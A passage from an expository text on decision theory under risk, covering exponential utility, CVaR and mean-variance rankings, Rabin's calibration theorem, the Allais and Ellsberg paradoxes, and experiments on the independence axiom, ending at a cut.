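As λ approaches zero, C approaches the mean. With λ = −0.1, the even chance of 11 or nothing is worth 4.06 to the agent, so it takes the sure 5. With λ = −0.02, the gamble is worth 5.20, so the agent gambles. Liu and Koenig's example has larger stakes and a λ of about −0.0000003. Their agent prefers a sure $4.5 million to an even chance of $10 million or nothing, and would accept as little as about $2.15 million instead of the gamble.

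With exponential utility, adding 1,000 to every outcome adds exactly 1,000 to C, so an agent's choice between two gambles does not depend on what it already owns. The square-root agent takes the sure 5 if it has nothing else, but gambles if it already has 1,000 in the bank, because ½√1011 + ½√1000 ≈ 31.710 is greater than √1005 ≈ 31.702.

If X is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(λX)] = exp(λμ + ½λ²σ²), so the certainty equivalent is

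C = μ + (λ/2)σ².

For normal lotteries, a risk-averse exponential utility gives the same ranking as the mean minus a fixed multiple of the variance. The multiple is half the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, though *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) omits the half.

### Which risk-sensitive objectives are expected utilities

Engineers and investors often express caution through a statistic of the results instead of a utility function. Such a statistic can rank lotteries by expected utility even if it is not an average. For instance, the exponential certainty equivalent contains a logarithm, which preserves the order. For the statistics below, the axiom to test is independence.

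Expected utility can represent a preference for the highest probability of reaching a fixed threshold. As with the courier's chance of a return of at least 5, this probability is the expected value of a utility that is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. This utility is neither concave nor convex. With a threshold of 5, the agent prefers the sure 5 to the gamble on 11, with expected utilities of 1 and 0.5, but with a threshold of 6 it prefers the gamble, by 0.5 to 0. Expected utility cannot represent a rule that ranks policies only by whether the probability is at least 95%, for the same reason that it cannot represent the earlier policy ordering with a threshold at one half.

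An agent that ranks gambles by their mean minus a multiple of their variance can choose a stochastically dominated option. Suppose the multiple is 1. An even chance of 10 or 0 has a mean of 5 and a variance of ½ × 5² + ½ × 5² = 25, so it scores 5 − 25 = −20. A sure 0 scores 0, so the agent turns down the chance of winning 10 even though it could lose nothing by accepting. This ranking also violates independence. The agent prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0, but if each is mixed evenly with a sure 0, the first becomes the gamble, the second remains a sure 0, and the preference reverses.

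A smaller multiplier only moves the problem to larger prizes. With a multiplier of 0.01, an even chance of 1,000 or nothing scores 500 − 0.01 × 250,000 = −2,000. For any multiplier *k* above zero, an even chance of nothing or a prize over 2/*k* scores lower than receiving nothing for certain. The rule avoids this problem when every available lottery is normally distributed, because it then ranks lotteries as exponential utility with λ = −2*k* does. Quadratic utility, *x* − α*x*², also depends only on the mean and variance, but its expected value, μ − α(μ² + σ²), includes the squared mean. It is an expected utility, though it falls once *x* exceeds 1/(2α), so economists normally restrict it to smaller amounts.

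Expected utility can represent an agent who maximises the probability of reaching a fixed level, but not one who maximises a *quantile*, the level that results fall at or below with a given probability. The median is the quantile at one half. Suppose an agent ranks options by their median and must choose between a sure 1 and a lottery that gives 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The medians are 1 and 0, so the agent prefers the sure 1. Suppose instead that each option is replaced, with probability 0.4, by a sure 10. The first option then gives 10 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, so its median is still 1. The second gives 10 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so its median is 10. The agent now prefers the second option, a reversal that expected utility does not allow.

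Quantiles also ignore how bad the results below them are. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, was designed to take account of this: it is the average result over the worst fixed share of cases. If Q(τ) is the quantile at probability τ, then for the worst share α

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(τ) dτ.

Marthe and colleagues describe it as a distorted mean, an average that gives some quantiles more weight than others. It is one of the rank-dependent theories that replace the independence axiom. With α = ½, we can compare a sure 1 with an even chance of 0 or 10, then mix each option evenly with a sure 10.

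| Lottery | Its worst half | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | all 1s | 1 |
| Even chance of 0 or 10 | all 0s | 0 |
| Sure 1, mixed evenly with a sure 10 | all 1s | 1 |
| Even chance of 0 or 10, mixed evenly with a sure 10 | 0s and 10s in equal parts | 5 |

The last lottery gives 0 with probability ¼ and 10 with probability ¾. Its worst half is made up equally of 0s and 10s, so the average there is (¼ × 0 + ¼ × 10)/½ = 5. The sure 1 was better before the mixing, with a worst-half average of 1 against 0, but the mixture containing it is worse, with 1 against 5. This violates independence, so no utility function can represent both preferences.

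CVaR never ranks a dominating lottery below the one it dominates, so this failure is less damaging than the failure of mean-variance ranking. How much it matters depends on the coin argument for independence. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the 10 or its chosen option, an agent that ranks by CVaR chooses the gamble before the toss, but would switch to the sure 1 on learning that the toss had not given it the 10. Someone who wants to penalise bad results without this reversal can minimise the average shortfall below a fixed target *t*, which is equivalent to maximising expected utility with u(*x*) = −max(*t* − *x*, 0).

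### Rabin's calibration theorem

Expected utility can represent risk aversion, but it has trouble with how much of it people show over small bets. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if someone maximises the expected value of a concave utility of final wealth, and turns down this bet at every wealth level, they must also turn down bets that almost anyone would accept. Cox and Sadiraj give a short derivation in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*.

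1. Refusing the bet at wealth *w* means that gaining 110 adds no more utility than losing 100 takes away. By concavity, each dollar gained adds at least u′(*w* + 110), and each dollar lost takes away at most u′(*w* − 100). So 110u′(*w* + 110) ≤ 100u′(*w* − 100).
2. The two wealth levels are 210 apart, so an extra dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much when the person is 210 richer. Since they refuse the bet at every wealth level, the value falls by at least this factor again with each further 210.
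3. Let an extra dollar now be worth 1. Then the first 210 gained is worth at most 210, the next at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. However large the gain, its total value is at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310.
4. In the other direction, each 210 lost makes a dollar worth at least 1.1 times as much. Losing 8 × 210 = 1,680 therefore costs at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402.

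Under expected utility, someone who refuses the small bet at every wealth level must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $1 billion, because no gain, however large, would make up for the loss.

An agent with exponential utility that refuses the bet at one wealth level refuses it at every level. Refusing it requires λ to be about −1/1,101 or lower, and an agent with such a λ also turns down every 50–50 bet that could lose more than about $763, however large the possible gain. The square-root agent avoids this problem because it takes the small bet whenever its wealth exceeds $551.25.

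The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) points out that the key assumption is that the person refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth. In one of Rabin's examples, a person refuses it at all wealth levels below $300,000, and so at $290,000 must refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano replied that a reasonable expected-utility maximiser would start accepting the small bet somewhere in such a range. But *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) shows that a much shorter range is enough. If someone refuses the small bet over a range of only $20,000, then at the bottom of that range they must refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million. They would not pay four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of the $10 million. It is hard to believe that people's attitude to a $100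 loss changes much within $20,000, so Palacios-Huerta and Serrano's reply doesn't seem enough to defend the utility of final wealth.

### Changes in wealth, rival theories and background risk

A better reply, from Cox and Sadiraj, is that the axioms do not fix what the outcomes are. If outcomes are changes in wealth, refusing the bet at every wealth level is one fact about one utility function, so there are no separate facts to accumulate across wealth levels. In their example, a change of *y* has utility *y*^0.9 if *y* is at least 1, and 0.9*y* + 0.1 if it is smaller. To accept an even chance of losing $100, this agent needs a gain of about $149, so it refuses the bet, which offers only $110. To accept an even chance of losing $1,680, it needs a gain of about $3,411, which is cautious but hardly absurd.

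If utility depends only on changes in wealth, final wealth no longer determines how good an outcome is. Having $1,100 after winning $100 can be better than having $1,100 after losing $100. Such a utility also can't explain why richer people might take more risks, so Cox and Sadiraj propose another model, in which utility depends on both initial wealth and the change. Both models satisfy independence. Rabin's theorem therefore rules out the combination of expected utility, utility defined on final wealth, and widespread caution over small stakes, but not expected utility itself.

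Giving up independence often doesn't avoid this problem if the agent still judges outcomes by final wealth. Safra and Segal study theories in which an agent ranks the lotteries near any given lottery almost as an expected-utility maximiser would, but with a utility function that depends on the given lottery. If risk aversion changes in a regular way between these functions, refusing small bets again implies refusing absurdly good large ones. Their results apply to many theories, including weighted utility, the family that contains the earlier agent with fanning indifference lines.

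Theories with a kink can escape this argument. In a case that Safra and Segal take from Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, any amount by which a result exceeds the lottery's certainty equivalent counts only half as much as an equal shortfall. The agent refuses to risk $100 on an even bet for a gain of less than $200, but accepts every even bet whose gain is more than twice the loss, however large the stakes. Theories that explain caution by transforming probabilities have their own calibration problem. Sadiraj's *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion* shows that explaining small-stakes caution this way can require extreme distortions of probability, with paradoxical consequences for other choices.

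Even the kinked theories have trouble explaining why people refuse small bets when they also face other risks. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, suppose that a person's wealth is already uncertain, for example because of investments, and that the bet is independent of it. Accepting the $100/$110 bet can bring the person up to at least *a* dollars if their wealth was between *a* − 110 and *a*, and can take them below *a* if it was between *a* and *a* + 100. If wealth is spread out enough for its probability density to change little over $210, the first range is more likely than the second because it is wider. When this holds for every *a*, accepting the bet stochastically dominates refusing it.

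The spread does not need to be large. If wealth follows a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, a standard deviation of $1,557 is enough for the $100/$110 bet and $7,785 for a $500/$550 bet. Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 invested in an American share index fund has an annual standard deviation of about $15,000. But a normal distribution's lower tail is too thin for the result, unless something such as limited liability stops wealth from falling below a floor. If that floor is zero and mean wealth is $100,000, the $100/$110 bet requires a standard deviation of $10,498.

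Yet Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler found that 71% of clients of an American bank, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, turned down a hypothetical bet to win $550 or lose $500. If those clients faced risks of the size and shape that Mu and colleagues describe, they either violated stochastic dominance or evaluated the bet separately from their other risks, which economists call narrow framing. Narrow framing is much more plausible. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that the results of the bet at hand come to mind more easily than background wealth. If narrow framing explains the refusals, they are poor evidence against independence, because any theory that respects dominance and counts all of a person's risks together would predict that the clients accept the bet.

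## The Allais choices and why no utility function fits them

Treating outcomes as changes in wealth can reconcile refusing the $100/$110 bet with independence, but it doesn't help with a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised. The choices involve only three outcomes, and many people answer in a way that contradicts expected utility whatever numbers we assign to the three. Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, offered prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Later versions usually have dollars:

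| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

The person chooses between A and B, and separately between C and D. Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a sure million for a 10% chance of five million. With C or D, they will probably win nothing, and a 10% chance seems hardly worse than an 11% chance, so they choose the larger prize.

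### No utilities fit both choices

Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. For an expected-utility maximiser, preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

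0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1),

which contradicts the inequality from A and B. Nothing here assumes that utility is concave, or even that more money is better.

Stronger risk aversion doesn't explain the Allais choices. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(5) = 1, an expected-utility maximiser prefers A to B when u(1) is above 10/11, and prefers C to D under the same condition. With u(1) = 0.95, A beats B by 0.95 to 0.9455 and C beats D by 0.1045 to 0.1, a margin of 0.0045 in both cases. Lowering u(1) to 0.85 makes the person less risk-averse and reverses both preferences.

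To see which axiom the choices violate, let L be a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. We can then split each of the four lotteries into two parts:

| Lottery | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | L | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | nothing |
| D | L | nothing |

A and B share an 89% chance of a million, and C and D share an 89% chance of nothing. Independence requires the person to ignore the shared part, so both choices should depend only on whether they prefer a sure million to L. Someone who chooses A and D violates independence, because they prefer the million when the other 89% brings a million but prefer L when it brings nothing.

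The split treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that the choices might violate this assumption rather than independence. Most theorists blame independence, partly because alternatives to expected utility are mathematically easier to build if they keep the assumption. Expected utility fails in either case, since the algebra used only the final probabilities.

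### The common ratio problem

Allais had a second kind of counterexample, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made a simple version of it famous in 1979. Most people would rather have a sure 3,000 than an 80% chance of 4,000. But when both chances of winning are divided by four, many of the same people prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

With u(0) = 0, choosing a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 means that u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Choosing a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000 means that 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Dividing the chances by four is the same as mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing, so the switch violates independence. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and the pattern in Allais's better-known problem the common consequence effect.

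### Certainty and fanning out

Kahneman and Tversky attributed both patterns to a *certainty effect*, a tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that are certain rather than merely probable. Switching from A to B raises the risk of winning nothing from zero to 1%, while switching from C to D raises it from 89% to 90%. When the outcomes are losses, certainty counts against an option. Machina reports that the common ratio pattern then tends to reverse: people would rather risk an 80% chance of losing 4,000 than accept a sure loss of 3,000, but prefer a 25% chance of losing 3,000 to a 20% chance of losing 4,000.

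The certainty effect is a natural description of these cases, but Mongin complains that its definition is too vague to test by varying the numbers systematically. It also doesn't obviously cover choices without a sure option. The French economist Morlat proposed one in 1952:

| Option | Guillotined | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1 million francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
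| Q | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| R | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| S | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Morlat reported that many people he considered reasonable preferred P to Q but S to R. Switching from P to Q moves 1% of the probability from 1,000 francs to the guillotine and turns a 50% chance of 2,000 francs into a 50% chance of a million. Switching from R to S makes exactly the same changes. Expected utility therefore requires anyone who prefers P to Q to prefer R to S as well, but doubling a small risk of death seems much worse than raising a risk from 49% to 50%.

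The probability triangle suggests a more general explanation. For Allais's lotteries, the horizontal axis is the chance of nothing and the vertical axis is the chance of $5 million. A is at (0, 0), B at (0.01, 0.10), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10), so the segments AB and CD both have a slope of 10. An expected-utility maximiser has parallel indifference lines. It chooses A and C if the lines are steeper than 10, or B and D if they are flatter. Choosing A and D requires lines that are steeper than 10 on the left of the triangle and flatter than 10 on the right, so they cannot be parallel.

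The common ratio problem can be drawn in a similar way, with nothing, 3,000 and 4,000 as the three outcomes. The sure 3,000 is at (0, 0) and the 80% chance of 4,000 is at (0.2, 0.8). The 25% chance of 3,000 is at (0.75, 0) and the 20% chance of 4,000 is at (0.8, 0.2). The segment joining each pair has a slope of 4, and the usual choices again require steeper indifference lines on the left than on the right.

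Lines that fan out can do this. The earlier agent with fanning lines would choose B over A, but a relative with different constants makes both pairs of choices. Suppose an agent scores lotteries by

V = (*p*₃ + 2)/(*p*₁ + 0.1),

where *p*₃ is the chance of the best outcome and *p*₁ the chance of the worst.

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 20 | 19.1 |
| C or D | 2.02 | 2.10 |
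| Sure 3,000 or 80% chance of 4,000 | 20 | 9.3 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 or 20% chance of 4,000 | 2.35 | 2.44 |

The slope of each indifference line equals its score, so this agent demands about ten times as much compensation for extra risk at A as at C.

Machina explains the psychology using the coin toss from the argument for independence, in which your choice matters only on heads. The better the result on tails, the less willing you are to take risks on heads. You may not want to risk more bad luck after just missing a million that you were very likely to get, but you may feel freer to gamble after escaping a high chance of getting nothing. Unlike the certainty effect, this explanation predicts reversals even when no option is certain, and later experiments have tested whether they occur.

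### The Paris debate of 1952

Allais thought the only real question about expected utility was whether a rational person should follow it. He did not devise his problem to show that people violate the theory. By Mongin's account, nearly everyone at the conference on risk held in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952 already accepted that people violated it, which pleased Allais. Samuelson, who defended the theory there, said he had given up its empirical validity and was interested in it as a standard for rational choice. Only Milton Friedman made a sustained effort to defend it as a description of behaviour.

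*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts how Allais put two hypothetical choices to Savage during a lunch break at a conference. The formal proceedings do not contain the problem. Savage chose A and D, which violated an axiom of the theory he was presenting there. In his 1954 book he admitted that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to those answers, but he now preferred C to D and believed he had corrected an error. *The Noble Savage* (The Big Questions, 2010) quotes his qualification that in an important sense preferences, being entirely subjective, cannot be in error, though he thought that in a subtler sense they could.

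Allais argued that deriving expected utility from axioms would not show that rationality requires it, because one could then ask whether a rational person must accept the axioms. He proposed a weaker definition, under which a rational person ranks the options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist and respects stochastic dominance. He was right that these requirements do not imply expected utility, because the agent with the score V meets all three and still chooses A and D.

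Someone who accepts independence can reply that Allais's list is too short. Mongin suggests that Allais expected this reply and so turned to what rational people actually choose, which he called the "experimental definition of rationality". He questioned people whose judgement he already trusted, mainly decision theorists and students at an elite engineering school. This is a weak test, because a good reputation or good exam results don't show that someone's choices between gambles are rational.

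Allais defended choosing A and D by appealing to prudence. A very prudent person may take A because it guarantees a large sum. C and D guarantee nothing, so the same person may sensibly choose D for its higher average payoff, which is $500,000 compared with $110,000 for C. Allais also argued, about another counterexample, that the chances in a lottery can complement one another. In A, an 11% chance of a million combines with an 89% chance of a million to make a certainty, so it may be worth more than the same 11% chance in C, which stands alone. This argument is more general because it could apply to chances that do not add up to certainty, but Allais later relied mostly on prudence.

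The obvious objection, which had persuaded Samuelson, is that only one branch of a lottery ever happens. Allais answered that Samuelson was reasoning from what a person would prefer after some of the uncertainty had gone, whereas someone choosing beforehand has to judge the lottery as a whole. That is a fair point against treating independence as a matter of logic, but it doesn't explain why the other 89 chances should matter if one of the 11 comes up. Two possible explanations are that a guaranteed million lets you buy a house before the draw, and that you would regret throwing away a sure million. In both, the outcome includes more than a sum of money, and describing outcomes this way may rescue expected utility.

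Even if prudence is a good reason to choose A and D, it doesn't follow that a rational person must choose them. Mongin thinks Allais was tempted by the stronger claim that some people would be irrational to follow expected utility. Mongin argues that this could be true only of someone whose considered rules of conduct allow only the Allais choices. After Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, economists mostly read the problem as an experimental refutation of expected utility and forgot that Allais had been arguing about rationality.

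### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage changed his mind by imagining a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The table uses the prizes from above, which are twice Savage's, and adds a fifth lottery, D′. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
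| D′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. So each choice only matters for tickets 1 to 11, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Savage was sure that he preferred A to B, so he concluded that he should prefer C to D.

Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had picked a convenient arrangement of the prizes. D′ gives the same 10% chance of $5 million as D, but wins on tickets 91 to 100. If we compare C with D′ and cross out the tickets on which they agree, what remains no longer matches A and B. Mongin considers this a refutation and calls Savage's reasoning specious. But it is hard to see why anyone should care which ten tickets win, and someone indifferent between D and D′ who prefers C to D must also prefer C to D′. Hagen's objection does show that Savage had to assume this indifference, but stating the problem in probabilities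 alone already assumes it. A defender of the Allais choices does better to reject the crossing-out itself and argue that a person may reasonably care about what the other 89 tickets would have paid.

The table also doesn't show which answer to change. Savage could have become consistent by keeping D and switching from A to B. He kept the preference he was surer of, but somebody else might be surer of D. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage reasoned his way to satisfying his axiom without starting from the premise that rationality requires it. They do not think this entitles economists to treat other people's violations as mistakes and correct them on their behalf.

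### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a similar violation for cases in which, unlike in Allais's problem, people don't know the probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You first choose whether to bet on red or on black, with a $100 prize if you win. You then choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the same prize. Many people choose red and then "black or yellow", the bets with known chances.

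There are only two outcomes, so an expected-utility maximiser picks the bet more likely to win, whatever the size of the prize. Let *b* be the probability you assign to black. Choosing red implies that *b* < 1/3. The chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3 and the chance of "red or yellow" is 1 − *b*, so choosing "black or yellow" implies that *b* > 1/3. No single probability fits both choices. The two choices together violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the bets within each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

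The probabilities in Allais's problem are given, and no utility function fits the choices, whereas Ellsberg's choices fit no probability of drawing black. An agent can make either pair of choices without the other. An agent that uses expected utility when it knows the probabilities, and otherwise judges a bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, makes Ellsberg's choices but never Allais's. It prefers red to black because their lowest chances are 1/3 and 0, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" because theirs are 2/3 and 1/3. An agent that assigns black a probability of 1/3 and ranks lotteries by V makes Allais's choices, but is indifferent between the two bets in each of Ellsberg's pairs.

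## What experiments show about violations of independence

Allais put his choices mainly to people whose judgement he trusted. Later experimenters have put similar choices to thousands of people, many of them students, to find out how often people violate independence and whether they do so in the direction he described.

Allais's two questions allow four pairs of answers. Choosing the safer option both times, or the riskier one both times, satisfies independence. The other two pairs violate it. In the *Allais pattern*, a person chooses the safer option when it is certain and the riskier one when neither option is certain. In the *reverse pattern*, they do the opposite. People who answered each question by tossing a coin would satisfy independence half the time, so a rate of 50% is no evidence that anyone follows the axiom. But coin-tossers would show the two violating patterns equally often,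 so experimenters look for a clear excess of one over the other.

Kahneman and Tversky made this excess famous in 1979, using hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. Participants chose between a sure 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reconstruct the pairs of answers from the published totals. About 59% of the 75 participants showed the Allais pattern, and almost nobody showed the reverse. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues reported that they had asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions. Most of the original results held, though some were weaker.

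### When the Allais pattern appears, vanishes and reverses

Other versions of the problem give much less uniform results. Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed 83 experiments from 30 studies, with 9,152 pairs of answers. The share of people who satisfied independence ranged from 26% to 95%. The table shows Kahneman and Tversky's experiment and six others by John Conlisk, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, Chris Starmer, and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues.

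| Experiment | Top prize (2010 dollars) | Satisfied independence | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | $751, hypothetical | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| Conlisk, 1989, usual wording | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, 1989, lotteries in three stages | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, 2012, Dutch public | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 51% | 34% | 16% |
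| Huck and Müller, 2012, Dutch public | $28, real | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Starmer, 1992 | $17, real | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| Baillon and colleagues, 2016 | $23, real | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Violations of independence are a good deal more common when the prizes are larger. Huck and Müller also ran the $28 version with hypothetical money, and 79% of the Dutch public satisfied independence, compared with 74% for real money. So the smaller prizes, rather than real payment, seem to explain most of the improvement on the 51% who satisfied it with larger prizes. Across all the experiments, the estimates of Blavatskyy and colleagues imply that multiplying real prizes by ten raises the share of people showing the Allais pattern by about 11 percentage points.

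How the lotteries are described also affects choices. Conlisk's three-stage version had the same final probabilities as the usual one, but the share of subjects showing the Allais pattern fell from 44% to 11%. Preferences that depend only on final probabilities cannot explain this drop. This drop supports Mongin's suspicion that some Allais choices come from how people handle stages rather than from a dislike of independence itself.

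The reverse pattern tends to appear when the riskier option moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst outcomes. In Allais's problem, switching from the sure million to the gamble moves 10% of the probability to the top prize and 1% to nothing. In Starmer's experiment, the switch moved 10% each way, so the second question offered a 20% chance of the middle prize or a 10% chance of the top one. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that people treat the 10% and 11% chances in Allais's second question as practically the same and just compare the prizes. People are unlikely to treat 10% and 20% that way, so the safer option looks better in Starmer's second question than in Allais's.

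Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais pattern "a fragile empirical finding". They are right, but the pattern's fragility does not show that people satisfy independence, because the reverse pattern also violates it. In the experiment by Baillon and colleagues, fewer people satisfied the axiom than would be expected if everyone had chosen by coin toss.

### Real prizes worth months of income

Experimenters almost never pay out the largest prizes, so the surveyed data cannot show how people would choose if a fortune were at stake. Some economists expected people to follow expected utility once the stakes were high enough, whereas Allais expected the opposite. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues tested this in *How Real is Hypothetical?* (2024) with 955 students in Kenya, where the researchers could afford prizes that were large relative to local incomes. The small prizes were 100 and 500 shillings,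 or about $0.80 and $4. The large ones were a hundred times as big, and the top prize of about $400 was worth four to five months' income for a typical participant.

Participants playing for real money answered only one of the two questions. Experimenters more often ask many questions and pay for one at random, but then even a "sure" prize is only a chance of a prize. Asking each person only one question avoids this problem but cannot identify which individuals violate independence. If everyone satisfied independence, though, the share of people choosing the safer option would be the same for both questions.

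| Prizes | Took the sure prize | Took the safer of two gambles | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 10 |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24 |
| Small, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 17 |
| Large, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 31 |

With large real prizes, the gap implies that at least 24% of people would show the Allais pattern if they answered both questions. This is more than twice the minimum for small prizes, and the increase is statistically significant (p = 0.024). Participants spent an average of 184 seconds on the decision when prizes were large, compared with 155 when they were small, so haste is unlikely to explain the increase.

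In both questions, people's choices for large real prizes were closer to their answers about large hypothetical prizes than to their choices for small real prizes. The older hypothetical experiments are therefore better evidence than their critics assumed. They are not perfect, since 17% of people said they would take the safer of the two gambles for large prizes, but 32% took it when the prizes were real.

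### Is certainty responsible?

Kahneman and Tversky explained the Allais pattern by the special appeal of certainty. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, argue that the design of the usual tests favours this explanation. Experimenters tend to choose gambles that most people will turn down for the sure prize. In Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem, 80% of participants took the sure 3,000, so at most 20% could show the reverse pattern.

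Jain and Nielsen instead spread 45 lotteries evenly over the probability triangle for prizes of $10, $20 and $30. Participants chose between some of these lotteries and a sure $20. They also chose between the same options after each was mixed with a sure $10, so that the original option kept 75%, 50% or 25% of the probability. The questions came in random order. Each of the 118 people in the main experiment made 68 choices, and the experimenters paid them for one choice picked at random.

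People who took the sure $20 chose the riskier option in 15% of the corresponding mixed comparisons, while people who took the gamble chose the safer option in 39%. Two thirds of all violations were of the second kind, the reverse of what the certainty effect predicts, and 81% of participants committed more violations of that kind than of the first. Each participant faced every comparison in four versions, one unmixed and three mixed. Participants showed the purest form of the certainty effect, choosing the safer option only when it was certain, in just 3% of these sets of four.

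The asymmetry persisted when Jain and Nielsen mixed the options with a lottery from the middle of the triangle (14% against 37%) and when they lowered the prizes to $0, $10 and $20 (19% against 33%). They tested the lower prizes because Elif Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues had argued that people avoid a zero prize more than they seek certainty. But when Jain and Nielsen repeated the original experiment online with 95 new participants, the result for choices involving certainty flipped, with mixing reversing 29% of the choices of the sure $20 and 24% of the choices of the gamble. So it is unclear whether the reverse pattern is generally more common over small stakes. It does seem clear that certainty cannot explain most violations, since people also switched often between comparisons in which neither option was certain.

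### How random errors can imitate a preference

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of options twice. Random errors of this kind can produce the usual result in the common ratio problem even when a person's underlying preferences satisfy independence.

Suppose that someone prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but makes more errors when two options are closer in expected utility. Suppose also that they choose the sure option 88% of the time. Dividing both chances of winning by four, to 25% and 20%, also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Under the logit model, a common model of random choice, they then choose the safer option only 62% of the time. If the errors are independent, this person shows the Allais pattern, choosing the sure option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, with probability 0.88 × 0.38 ≈ 0.33. They show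 the reverse pattern with probability 0.12 × 0.62 ≈ 0.07. An experimenter who tested many such people would find about four and a half times as many violations in Allais's direction as in the other, although none of their preferences violates independence.

Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and colleagues tested this argument in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). Participants showed the common ratio effect when they chose between lotteries, but not when they put values on them, a task in which random errors should not favour either direction. Gneezy and colleagues object that the participants had little at stake, since the payments that depended on their answers averaged $1.51. They also point out that experimenters usually reward honest valuations by using a list of choices of which only one counts, and that this removes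 the certainty that Allais thought important.

The argument is much weaker against Allais's main problem, where the difference in expected utility is the same in both questions (0.0045 in the earlier calculation). Errors that depend only on this difference would make each person equally likely to take the safer option in both questions, so they cannot produce the 24-point gap in Kenya. Errors could explain that gap only if they depended on something else, such as how complicated the options look.

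Random errors do not obviously explain the reverse pattern either. Jain and Nielsen compared gambles that a majority of participants preferred to the sure $20 with gambles that a similar majority rejected. If people were maximising expected utility with random errors, switching should be equally common for both sets of gambles, but it was more common when the majority had preferred the gamble. However, the size of a majority is only a rough guide to how strongly each individual feels.

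Another way to deal with errors is to repeat each choice many times. In a 2022 study, Simone Ferrari-Toniolo, Leo Chi U Seak and Wolfram Schultz did this with three monkeys over several months and thousands of choices. Mixing both options with the same third option seldom changed which one a monkey chose more often, but it frequently changed how often the monkey chose it.

### Larger departures from consistency and dominance

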